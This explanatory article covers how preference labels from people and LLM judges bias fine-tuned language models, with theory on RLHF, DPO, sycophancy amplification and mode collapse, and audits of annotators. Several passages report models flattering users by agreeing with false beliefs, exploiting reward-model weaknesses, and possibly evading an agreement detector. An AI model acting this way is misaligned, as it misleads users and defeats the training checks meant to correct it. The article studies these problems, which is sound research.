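# How human-labelled and synthetic fine-tuning data bias language models and limit their generalisation

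## How labelled examples are made and used in fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it in two phases. The first uses an enormous amount of ordinary text and gives the model broad knowledge but no settled way of answering people. The second, fine-tuning, trains it further on a much smaller set of examples that show a good answer or mark which of two answers is better. Some of these examples come from people and the rest from other language models. Text and labels that come from a model are called synthetic data.

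Fine-tuning shapes a chatbot's tone, formatting, refusals and much of its skill at following instructions. The chatbot can therefore learn a systematic bias in the examples, whether that bias came from the people who judged the answers or from the model that wrote them. The examples also cover only a small part of what users later ask, and a chatbot that behaves well on familiar prompts may not behave well on others. Both problems start with how developers build the data and how a single label changes the model.

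### Learning from example answers

A base model has only been pretrained. When asked a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because ordinary text contains both continuations. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A useful model should know about the misconception but not assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

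The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with example answers and adjust the model's weights to make those answers more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the quantity to maximise is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

maximise Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the model, x is the prompt, and yₜ is the t-th token of the example answer. The term inside the logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. The sum usually excludes text that the model did not have to write. In the Amazon recipe described in *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens in the SFT data contributed to the sum; the rest were in system messages, users' turns and tool output.

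Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce everything in an example response, so it makes factual errors and cheerful greetings more likely as well as sound arguments. It doesn't show the model which outputs to avoid.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers therefore also collect preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one chosen and one rejected. The choice may come from an annotator (a person who writes or judges answers for training) or an LLM judge (a language model that compares or grades answers). An LLM judge's labels are called AI feedback.

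To turn choices into a training signal, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The formula gives each answer a hidden score r, and the sigmoid function σ converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability.

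A reward model estimates these scores. The classic form is a language model with an extra output layer that returns a single number for any prompt and answer. Developers fit it by minimising −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over all pairs, where y⁺ is the chosen answer and y⁻ the rejected one. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Some newer reward models reason in words before they score. NVIDIA's model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) compares the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 to 6.

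Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the language model to earn high scores from a reward model fitted to human judgements. Its objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E denotes the average over prompts x and over answers y that the model itself writes during training. The starting model, usually the product of SFT, is π₀, and KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from it. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. Its weight is β, so a larger β in this formula holds the model closer to its starting point. (Some theoretical work uses the same letter for the opposite quantity, optimisation pressure, where a larger β means that training moves the model further.)

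Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues began from a known result, that the best possible model under the RLHF objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to one prompt, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

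L = −E[log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x)/π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x)/π₀(y⁻ | x)))]

In this formula, E is the average over the pairs in the dataset. DPO and RLHF have the same optimum in theory but use data differently. Standard DPO learns only from answers already in the dataset. In RLHF, the model writes new answers throughout training, so the reward model has to score text that no annotator has seen. NVIDIA reports in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that larger and more capable models increasingly exploit the reward model's weaknesses at this step.

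### One pair, from prompt to weight update

Suppose a dataset builder takes a prompt from a log of conversations, in which a user asked how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Two models answer it. One says the egg needs six minutes in boiling water and then a cold bath. The other gives the same six minutes under a heading, adds a list of equipment and ends by offering more recipes. The judge prefers the longer answer, which becomes y⁺.

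Let DPO start with β = 0.1. At the first step π and π₀ are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log σ(0), or about 0.69. The weights then move in this direction, where ∇ marks the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest:

β · σ(r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺)) · [∇ log π(y⁺ | x) − ∇ log π(y⁻ | x)]

Here r̂(y) is β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), the reward implied by the model's own probabilities. The factor in front of the bracket scales the update, and the sigmoid in it starts at 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of the long answer by 4 and lowered that of the short one by 6. The implied rewards are then 0.4 and −0.6, and the sigmoid falls to 0.27, which gives the pair about half its initial weight.

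The term in brackets sets the direction of the update. An answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, so the update makes the heading, the equipment list and the closing offer all more likely. The six minutes appear in both answers, so there the two terms push against each other. The formula doesn't include the judge's reason for preferring the longer answer, so the heading becomes more likely even if the judge liked the answer's thoroughness and was indifferent to its heading. Only other pairs, in which the answer with a heading is rejected, can correct this.

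### The choices behind a dataset

Every step in the egg example could have gone differently, starting with the choice of prompt. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data are all public. The preference set for the family's Instruct models has about 260,000 prompts, including real chats, mathematics, code and safety tests. When the team raised the share of coding prompts, scores on coding benchmarks fell, so a prompt's topic is evidently a poor guide to what a model learns from its pair of answers.

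The source of the candidate answers matters as much, because a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew answers from 30 models and compared nine ways of choosing two answers to pair. A builder can pick at random, have a judge grade every answer and keep the best and the worst, or pair answers from a large and a small model in the same family. The Olmo team found that better answers do not always make better pairs. After SFT, its development model averaged 51.9 on nine benchmarks, and training on an older preference set raised that to 55.5. Training on a new set, built with stronger answer models and a stronger judge, raised it only to 55.4, probably because the chosen and rejected answers had become too alike. Adding weak models and always rejecting the worst answer brought the average to 57.4.

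Olmo 3 labelled its pairs of answers in two ways. GPT-4.1 judged about half of them. The rest were labelled without a judge, by counting the answer from the larger model, Qwen3 32B, as chosen and the one from Qwen3 0.6B as rejected. Human labels cost far more per pair than synthetic ones (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026, *Human or Synthetic?*), but the price difference doesn't show whether the two are equally reliable. Judges also need instructions. Human annotators work from written guidelines, and the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* can judge by any principles a developer supplies, or by general helpfulness if there are none.

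When annotators disagree, developers can keep every vote or record only the majority's choice. Suppose seven of ten annotators prefer answer A to answer B. If developers keep all ten votes, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(7/3), about 0.85. If they record only the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it would if all ten annotators had preferred A.

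The last step is to filter the examples. NVIDIA found that some of the models writing data for *Nemotron 3 Nano* sometimes produced nationalistic narratives or text that favoured particular political entities, so it deleted examples that matched patterns such as "our nation/party". This kind of filter misses the same attitude when it is expressed in other words.

### Bias, noise and generalisation

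Label bias is a systematic tendency for labels to favour a feature that the dataset was not meant to reward. It differs from random noise, such as the mistakes of a tired or careless judge. If a judge would prefer the better answer 80% of the time and one label in ten then flips at random, the better answer still wins 74% of comparisons. Collecting more labels averages out this noise, at extra expense, but does not remove bias. If the judge instead adds one point to the score of any longer answer, a long answer that is half a point worse than its rival wins 62% of the time, however many labels are collected. Training may also amplify the bias, under conditions that theory can specify.

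Length bias is well documented. In a fifth of the unfiltered Olmo 3 pairs, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer than the rejected one. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to the GPT judge's tendency to prefer long answers and to large models writing longer answers than small ones. The second cause doesn't depend on the judge, so the candidate answers can introduce a bias on their own. Models trained on such pairs became markedly wordier, so the team capped the difference at 100 tokens in the chat and multi-turn data.

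Song (2026), in *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models*, surveys other biases of LLM judges, including a preference for text from their own model family and for whichever answer comes first. A builder can easily cancel the effect of position by showing each pair in both orders. Swapping the order doesn't remove the effects of length and style, because these are properties of the answers themselves. Song also describes panels of different models whose pooled verdicts average out individual noise, but pooling cannot remove a preference that all the judges share.

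Generalisation is what a trained model does with inputs unlike its training data. It can fail when a skill does not carry over to those inputs. Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B scored 88.8 on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions that its team used during development, and 39.7 on IFBench, which has instruction types the team had held back. The gap may overstate the failure, because IFBench may be harder. In the 7B Think model, the later training stages raised the two scores by similar amounts, 10 and 12 points.

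A model can also generalise too broadly, carrying a habit into situations where nobody wanted it. One example is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user who needs correction. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the rate of sycophantic agreement in the 7B Olmo 3 model more than doubled after DPO, although the preference data were neutral. The rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed.

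### How current recipes mix human and synthetic data

In published recipes from 2025 and 2026, models wrote most of the example answers. People wrote many of the chat prompts in Olmo 3, but models wrote most of the answers, and the team replaced older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers with new ones from GPT-4.1. *Rufus-Air* uses 9.01 million SFT examples from 17 public datasets, many of them model-written, and no new human annotation. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the SFT data for *K2-Horizon* (2026). A model that writes training text for another is called the teacher, and the model trained on that text is the student. Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote training text for Olmo 3, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* and *K2-Horizon*, and for some of the public datasets in *Rufus-Air*. A bias in one popular teacher could therefore reach several developers' models.

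Human judgement enters mainly through the reward model. NVIDIA trained the reward model for *Nemotron 3 Nano* on three datasets: HelpSteer3, which contains human preferences; votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare models; and a synthetic safety set. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses all three. Human labels can also reach the final model indirectly, through other models. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA collected new preference data and used RLHF to train a specialist teacher for chat. The Super model then learned from that teacher and others for reasoning, vision and software tasks.

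Most recipes also include verifiable rewards, which are training scores from an automatic check such as a unit test or a known answer. Chang and colleagues run most of these stages early and leave RLHF until last, because a model can game a judge's opinion of open-ended writing more easily than it can game a unit test.

### Kinds of evidence

A model may not learn a bias that is present in its training data, and researchers cannot tell from a model's bias alone which part of its training caused it. They have used six kinds of evidence, each suited to a different question.

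| Evidence | What researchers do | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Derive the effect of leaning labels from the training objectives | When should training shrink, keep or enlarge a leaning? |
| Audits of labels | Look for features that predict which answer won | What do the labels reward in practice? |
| Retraining experiments | Change the raters, labels, tone or teacher and train again | Does that ingredient cause the change in the model? |
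| Comparisons across training stages | Test one model before and after each stage | Where in training does a leaning appear? |
| Generalisation tests | Try models and reward models on inputs unlike their data | How far does the training carry over? |
| Records from deployed chatbots | Study incidents and conversations after release | Does the problem reach users? |

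## What theory predicts when the labels lean one way

Annotators who only slightly favour one kind of answer can produce a model that gives it most of the time. The reason lies in the optimum of the RLHF objective, the same result from which DPO is derived. With β now standing for optimisation pressure, which is one divided by the earlier penalty weight, the optimum is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

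where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short proof. For one prompt, the objective is Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y)), and a Lagrange multiplier keeps the sum of the probabilities at one. Where the derivative with respect to π(y) is zero, log π(y) equals log π₀(y) + β r(y) plus a constant. Exponentiating both sides gives the formula.

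Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the ratio of two answers' probabilities. Training to the optimum multiplies that ratio by exp(β × reward gap). Under Bradley-Terry, exp(reward gap) is the odds that annotators prefer the first answer to the second, so the ratio is multiplied by those odds raised to the power β. When β is large, a slight preference among annotators becomes a strong one in the model.

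### A worked example

Suppose a user states a false belief, and a model can either agree with it or correct it. Annotators choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of log(0.62/0.38), or about 0.5, reproduces this rate. Assume for now that every agreeing answer gets a reward of 0.5 and every correcting answer gets 0. The table shows how training to the optimum changes a model that initially agrees 30% of the time and one that initially agrees 1% of the time.

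| β | Factor on the odds of agreeing | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 54% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 76% | 6.9% |

At β = 4 the first model agrees 76% of the time, although annotators preferred agreement in only 62% of comparisons. The objective does not reward matching the 62%. The labels only give agreeing answers a half-point lead in reward, and the probability of those answers approaches 100% as β rises. The egg example used a DPO penalty weight of 0.1, which corresponds to β = 10. At that value the optimal model would agree about 98% of the time.

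### The covariance theorem

Rewards in practice vary within each group. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general case. Let g(y) be 1 for an answer with some unwanted feature and 0 for any other answer. They proved that training to the optimum changes the frequency of the feature by

E_π[g] − E_π₀[g] = Cov(g, exp(β r)) / Z

where the covariance is over the starting model's own answers. It is positive when answers with the feature tend to have larger weights exp(β r). To study sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues let g mark agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies.

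Because g takes only two values, the result reduces to a comparison of two groups. If p is the starting frequency of the feature, m₁ the average of exp(β r) among answers that have it and m₀ the average among the rest, then

change in frequency = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

In the worked example at β = 2, m₁ is 2.72, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.52. The change is 0.21 × 1.72 / 1.52, or 24 percentage points, which raises the agreement rate from 30% to 54%, as before. If a model almost never agrees with a false belief, the factor p(1 − p) is close to zero, so moderate training can't shift the rate much, as the last column of the table shows.

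For small β, exp(β r) is roughly 1 + β r, so the change is roughly β · p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' mean rewards. Under weak optimisation, agreement therefore rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Checking this "mean-gap condition" requires only a reward model and a sample of answers of each kind.

The mean gap can give the wrong prediction at higher pressure, because a few answers with very high rewards dominate an average of exponentials. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which every agreeing answer scores 1 and correcting answers score 0, except for a rare few that score much higher. If one correction in a hundred scores 5, a model that starts at 30% agreement moves to 39% at β = 0.5, 32% at β = 1 and 1% at β = 2. A few flattering answers with extreme scores could likewise drive agreement up even where corrections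 score higher on average.

Developers can also apply a reward model without training on it. In best-of-N sampling, the starting model writes N answers and the developer returns the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues showed that this changes the frequency of a feature by

N · Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the ranking of answers enters this formula, so a tiny reward gap can do as much as a large one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-4 returns a correction only when all four answers are corrections. Agreement then goes from 30% to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, whether the gap is 0.5 or 0.005.

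### From annotators' choices to a reward gap

Optimisation can amplify a leaning in the reward but doesn't create one. To trace the leaning back to the labels, Shapira and colleagues considered mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. B is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing answer. If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, the mean reward gap between the agreeing and correcting answers equals B.

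B can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because an answer that almost always loses lowers B by more than an answer that usually wins raises it. Suppose four in five agreeing answers beat a correction 70% of the time, while the fifth is so obsequious that it wins only 2% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 56% of comparisons overall, but B is about −0.1. Weak training would reduce agreement slightly. Stronger training would increase it, from 30% to about 44% at β = 1, because the model can drop the obsequious answers and keep the agreeing answers that usually win. Neither the overall win rate nor B alone is therefore enough to predict the effect of training.

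The Bradley-Terry formula requires log-odds to add up, so the odds of A against C and of C against D fix the odds of A against D. Real choices may also break this rule. Shapira and colleagues constructed four answers that violate it, with a B of 0.32 and a fitted reward gap of −0.07. They also proved that if all the win probabilities on mixed pairs, true and fitted, lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are off by ε on average, the reward gap is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For the 62% example with δ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a positive gap only if the average error is below about 4.4 percentage points, which is a demanding standard for a reward model on questions where people disagree.

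Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may favour agreement with a falsehood because the agreeing answer feels more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They did not test this conjecture. They also take their analysis as support for AI feedback, which they say avoids annotators' biases. But the theorems apply to any source of labels, so an LLM judge that favours agreement would produce the same reward gap.

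### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the mean gap on questions from SycophancyEval, a test set in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply with "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they instructed a model to support the user's view in 64 answers and to put accuracy first in another 64. They then scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged a reply.

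So the reward favoured correction on most prompts. How training changes the overall rate depends on the size of the gaps, how often the starting model agrees, and how many prompts lean each way. The measured gaps may also reflect style, because the two sets of answers came from different instructions and could differ in length or warmth. The experiment did not control for either.

In a second experiment, Shapira and colleagues split the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, agreement rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Because the best-of-N theorem is exact, the experiment mainly tested whether a gap measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, and it did. They also found more sycophancy in a public model after reinforcement learning than in its SFT version. This fits the theory but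 doesn't show that the reward gap caused the increase.

### A penalty on agreement

If the reward gap causes the drift, subtracting the right amount from the reward of agreeing answers should stop it. Shapira and colleagues derived that amount. On prompts with a false belief, the corrected reward is r(x, y) − λ for an agreeing answer and r(x, y) for any other, with

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(m₁/m₀)}

In the worked example, λ equals the reward gap of 0.5 at every β, and agreement stays at 30%. Among all models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty is the closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The penalty does not change the relative probabilities within each group, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the reward model about tone or clarity. A separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry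 over to new prompts, so the paper also describes a single λ that holds agreement constant on average.

The penalty only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any already in the starting model remains. It also needs a detector for agreement and a way to tell which of the user's beliefs are false. Agreement is often implicit, and a model trained with the penalty may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. No one has yet tested whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

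### How closely real training follows the formula

All the results for trained models assume that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops early, and a neural network with shared weights cannot adjust each answer's probability independently. Stopping early would make the drift smaller than the formula predicts, but the network's limits can make it larger. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the previous one and so could not represent the ideal solution. The reward was 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other. At a pressure of β = 50, the trained models produced valid outputs 99.6% of the time but had lost almost all variety. Their distance from the ideal distribution averaged 0.70 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), while the best bigram models came within 0.36. The pattern held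 for all eight random starting models. Bigram models are far simpler than language models, but the experiment shows that a model can get nearly all the available reward and still end up far from the theoretical optimum.

The theory also takes the size of the label bias as given. The 62% in the example is an assumption, and measuring the actual figure requires auditing real datasets. The theorems also don't cover a reward model's errors on answers unlike its training data, which are a separate problem under heavy optimisation.

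### Typicality bias and the loss of variety

Asked five times for a joke about coffee, a fine-tuned model may tell the same joke five times, where the base model would tell several. This narrowing of a model's output is called mode collapse. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace it to a leaning in the labels. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so annotators may favour the more conventional of two equally good answers. A base model's probability for an answer is a rough measure of how conventional it is, which suggests writing the reward as

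r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + a · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real merit, π₀ is the base model and a is the strength of the typicality bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + aβ) · exp(β r_true(x, y))

Typicality bias raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than one. Take three equally good jokes with base probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bias, they keep those shares at any β. With aβ = 1, the power is 2 and the shares become about 66%, 24% and 11%. With a power of 4, the first joke's share rises to 87%. Because the bias breaks ties between equally good answers, its effect should be greatest in creative writing and other tasks with many good answers.

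Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer that was more probable under a base model received the higher helpfulness rating more often than not. The estimate of a was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM-4.5. A one-standard-deviation lead in log probability raised an answer's odds of receiving the higher rating by a factor of 1.42 to 1.47. In a further test on four preference datasets, five smaller base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of those datasets, so the pattern isn't limited to human labels.

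This is good evidence that labels and base-model probabilities go together, but weaker evidence of a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the more probable one may be better written. The further test on four datasets did not match the answers for quality at all. The estimates of a also can't be put directly into the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated a from the average log probability per token, whereas the theory uses the log probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, an estimate of 0.57 per token becomes an a of 0.0057, which at β = 10 gives a power of only 1.06. Even that power may matter, because long answers can differ enormously in total probability, but its effect is much weaker than squaring.

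Zhang and colleagues tested a change of prompt rather than retraining a model on labels without the bias. They asked the model for five answers along with their probabilities, which raised the diversity of creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of direct requests. Much of the variety therefore survives fine-tuning. Most of the gain came from asking for several answers at once. On jokes, for example, the diversity score was 30.0 for direct requests, 58.8 for a plain list and 62.5 for a list with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that adding probabilities did about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse. A better prompt would help whatever had caused the collapse, so its success is only weak evidence about the role of the labels.

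### Other explanations for mode collapse

Mode collapse can occur even when the labels are unbiased. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, showed that the optimum itself tends to be concentrated when the KL penalty is weak, or when all correct answers earn the same verifiable reward. In the formula for the optimum, a weak penalty means a large β, and at β = 10 a half-point lead in reward multiplies the ratio between two answers by about 148. When rewards are equal, the ratio doesn't change, so a correct answer that began a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward. On this account, the KL penalty only counteracts the pressure toward collapse, and developers have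 to tune it carefully to balance the two.

Collapse can also begin before any preference training. Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026), in *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, gave two open model families, OLMo 2 and Tulu 3, 15 tasks such as picking a random digit or rolling a die, each phrased in 100 ways. The base models' choices varied widely with the phrasing. After SFT, nearly all the phrasings produced the same distribution, which closely matched one the base model had already given for some phrasing. DPO and reinforcement learning then concentrated the choices further. The share of probability on the options this distribution favoured rose to about 1.43 times its starting level in OLMo 2 and 1.28 times in Tulu 3. These results may not extend to open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

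But SFT doesn't always reduce variety. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) divided how often two answers from a model match by how often two people's answers match. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a ratio of 2 means it has half as many effective choices. They fine-tuned four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before this training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. The fourth started closest to 1, but small amounts of data made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all four models were within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. On programming problems, the models started with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human solutions moved them toward 1 from both directions.

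The theory explains why the direction varies. Differences between training runs and the square of the model's average error both make its answers coincide more often. A third term, which depends on whether the average error falls on answers that are common or rare in the data, can add to these two or outweigh them. The probability that two answers coincide provably differs between model and data by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. With a divergence of 0.01, for instance, the difference can't exceed 0.1. A model that learns its data well must therefore be about as varied as the data.

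This result is compatible with typicality bias because the two concern different training targets. The survey data recorded many people's answers to each question, so a model had to learn the variety in those answers to fit the data well. A dataset with one answer per prompt from a single teacher offers much less variety. In preference training, the target is the optimum in the formula above, which is already narrower than the base model if the labels favour familiar text. Skobelev and colleagues point out that more preference data would not remove this narrowing.

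Comparisons of real models differ on when diversity is lost. Skobelev and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that RLHF made summaries less diverse but did not meaningfully change diversity in instruction following. They also cite Karouzos and colleagues (2026), who found that some model families lose most of their diversity during SFT and others during DPO.

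## Audits of human preference labels

Researchers measure the biases in human labels by auditing existing datasets. They check who gave the labels, whether a labeller makes the same judgement when shown the same item twice, and what the preferred answers have in common.

### Who the annotators are

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), a 404 Media investigation, reported that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and critique the replies. Internal documents showed contractors training the chatbot to be less sycophantic and not to anthropomorphise itself. Such labels reflect the company's instructions as well as the annotators' tastes, and the instructions may counteract a bias annotators would otherwise introduce.

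Annotators' pay and expertise vary widely. Nieman Lab described a freelance journalist in California who rated anonymised chats against a rubric, mostly in 30-minute blocks, on projects that typically paid $17 to $20 an hour. Labour brokers such as Mercor and Surge also recruit lawyers, bankers and programmers. These professionals can earn $150 an hour or more, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026), and sometimes hundreds of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025).

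The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 data workers in the United States, whose median pay was $15 an hour. Of these, 87% said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. Among those who had an estimated time per task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey covered many kinds of data work, so the figures may not hold for people who compare chatbot answers.

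Hurried annotators may make more random mistakes, but they may also rely on features that are quick to judge, such as length or a confident tone, which would bias their labels in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress could have a similar effect. If strain makes annotators favour emotionally intense answers, for example, and many of them work under the same conditions, their labels will shift together. This hypothesis has not yet been tested, though there is a plan for doing so. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, not from work on preference pairs.

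### Contractors who use AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which puts the workforce on some projects at more than ten thousand. One contractor said they saw people use AI "all the time". A contractor who admitted using it shared what they said was a termination letter. Mercor, which had hired two of the three, said that its contracts prohibit using language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one.

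These accounts show that the practice exists but not how common it is, and it is difficult to detect. On OpenAI projects, reviewers check other contractors' work, but internal rules forbid them to use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. Most of these clues are in written feedback, so reviewers have no text to inspect when a contractor asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, waits a minute and clicks on its choice.

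Some labels that developers buy as human judgements may therefore be AI feedback, with the biases of an LLM judge. If many contractors consult the same few chatbots, their labels will share the chatbots' biases.

Cox also interviewed a fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies and either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A few such annotators reduce the preferred answer's lead but don't reverse the preference. If one annotator in ten chooses at random, an answer that would have won 80% of comparisons wins 77%, and its lead in reward falls from 1.39 to 1.21.

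### Asking the same person twice

Even a careful annotator may have no settled view to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that RLHF often treats answers given without a settled view as real preferences. They draw on survey research going back to Converse (1964), who found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. He called an answer with no opinion behind it a non-attitude. In other cases, people form a judgement on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. For example, they respond differently to a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate.

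Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four categories and recommend a different treatment for each. Developers should drop or downweight non-attitudes. They should interpret constructed preferences with caution and improve how they ask for them. Measurement artefacts, which come from misread tasks and similar failures, call for clearer tasks or better screening. Only genuine preferences should serve as a full training signal.

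The paper proposes four consistency checks to tell these apart. An annotator can judge the same item on two occasions, judge two wordings of the same content, judge the same options in a different order, or judge several items that involve the same value. Someone who fails the first check may have no opinion, and someone who fails the second may be reacting to the wording. The checks don't catch annotators who understand the task differently. One person may always read "helpful" as "informative" and another as "emotionally supportive", and both can be consistent.

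Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first two checks to PRISM, in which people scored chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, in which they scored how harmful prompts were. Both datasets use scores out of 100. The team paired similar items scored by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 20% of 683 pairs were inconsistent, as were 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

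The median annotator's own rate was 37% in PluriHarms and 56% in PRISM, where the overall rate was only 20%. Both PRISM figures can be correct only if the less consistent half of the annotators supplied at most about 35% of the pairs. Many of the individual rates in PRISM are probably based on very few comparisons.

PRISM also contains 44 cases in which one annotator gave an identical prompt and answer scores that differed by 15 to 90 points. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. But they distinguished the two by whether the content gave any basis for a preference, so erratic scores for a greeting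 were bound to count as a non-attitude. The proportions also can't show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset, because the 44 cases include only inconsistent scores.

The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of prompts. In three pairs, the prompts had the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of annotators' paired scores on these differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In the other four pairs, one prompt was clearly more harmful, but annotators rated the less harmful prompt as more harmful by over 15 points in 8% of the paired scores. With so few pairs, one oddly worded prompt could greatly change these rates.

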